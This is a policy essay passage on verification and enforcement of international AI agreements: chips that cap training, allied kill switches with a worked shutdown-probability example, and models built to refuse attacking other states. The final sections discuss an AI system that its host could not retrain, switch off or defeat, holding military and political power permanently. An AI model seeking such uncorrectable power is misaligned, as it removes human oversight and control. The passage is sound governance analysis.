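Aarne and Petrie describe a sealed processor that could enforce limits on a chip's use as well as report it. For example, it could refuse to train a model above a certain size until it had passed agreed safety tests. The chip would accept new rules only with digital signatures from all, or nearly all, of the governments in the agreement, so a host could not cancel the rules alone. The host could start making chips without the processor, but that would take time and give other governments a chance to react.

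Such chips could support two kinds of promise. A balance-of-power guarantee would stop one country from getting far ahead, perhaps by capping the computing power it used or by giving each bloc a veto over the others' chips. The other would prevent a host from running a new model until it had shared the model with certain other countries. This would address monopoly directly but would probably need a trusted third party to hold the model.

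Under a sovereignty guarantee, the host would keep its lead but promise not to threaten other countries' independence. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips might one day be used to prove that a military drone would take part only in defence, though they count this among their most speculative ideas. Leading states would prefer such a guarantee because they could still profit from AI while giving rivals less reason to attack their data centres. Weaker states might prefer a balance of power, because they would be too far behind to bargain if the leader later developed a threatening technology that nobody had foreseen when it made its promise.

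The main objection is that a chip can detect what calculation it is running but not what people will do with the result. It may be unable to distinguish steering a drone that carries parcels from steering one that carries bombs. A size limit on training is therefore much easier to enforce than a ban on coercing other countries. The signature requirement also creates a risk, because a government that secretly found a way around the rules could refuse to sign the fix, leaving everyone else bound by them.

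### Shutdown rights for allies

The Forethought newsletter essay proposes a kill switch for American data centres, which would let allies enforce a chips-for-access bargain after an embargo was no longer effective. Scher and colleagues mention similar options for their treaty, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

Allies would know at once if Washington broke the deal, but they could still hesitate to impose the penalty because Washington might retaliate. Expiring licences would reduce that hesitation. If American chips needed new approval from allies every month, an ally could impose the penalty by doing nothing, and Washington would have to persuade it to renew the approval.

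The number of governments that must act together to stop the chips also matters. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five allies has its own switch, a 50% chance of using it after real misuse, and a 2% chance each year of using it wrongly, perhaps because a hacker stole the codes. If the chances are independent, at least one ally would respond to real misuse 97% of the time, but a wrongful shutdown would occur in about one year in ten. If three of the five had to act together, wrongful shutdowns would almost disappear, but the chance of a response to misuse would fall to 50%. In this example, a design that Washington could tolerate would also deter it less.

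A host might agree to this before it had a large lead, while it still badly needed foreign chips. It would have to accept that a foreign government, or someone who had stolen that government's codes, could shut down American hospitals and banks that used the same data centres. The arrangement, like the bargain it enforces, would do little for the host's own citizens.

### Models that refuse to attack other states

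An agreement could instead require the host to build models that refuse to attack or dominate other countries. The refusals would have to survive retraining, which ordinary safeguards do not. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think that with a few years of research, developers could probably design models that refuse to violate international agreements, at least for models like those of 2024. They warn that this may be extremely difficult with more capable models.

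Other countries would have to confirm that the host was using the model they had tested. Secure hardware could help by running only code that both sides had approved, without revealing the model's weights. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough to resist a determined government, and tests for many important kinds of behaviour are still unreliable.

The Forethought essay explains why a host might accept the limit anyway. The United States could still grow rich from superintelligence and defend itself. In return, other countries would have less reason to attack its data centres and more reason to cooperate with it. If the United States never intended to conquer them, giving up the option might not seem a great loss.

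A model's refusal binds the host only if the host cannot get around it. Washington would have to be unable to retrain the model, switch it off, build another or send soldiers to destroy its data centres. That would mean permanently handing military and political power to an AI system, which the essay acknowledges may seem insane to Americans. Foreign inspectors would also have to judge whether people could ever defeat the system, which the essay compares to predicting the winner of a civil war.

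Allies could make a smaller request now, asking the US government to publish the rules that govern the models its agencies use and to require military models to follow international law. The government could agree without giving up control, but it could also change the rules later. Its dispute with Anthropic suggests that it would resist the request.
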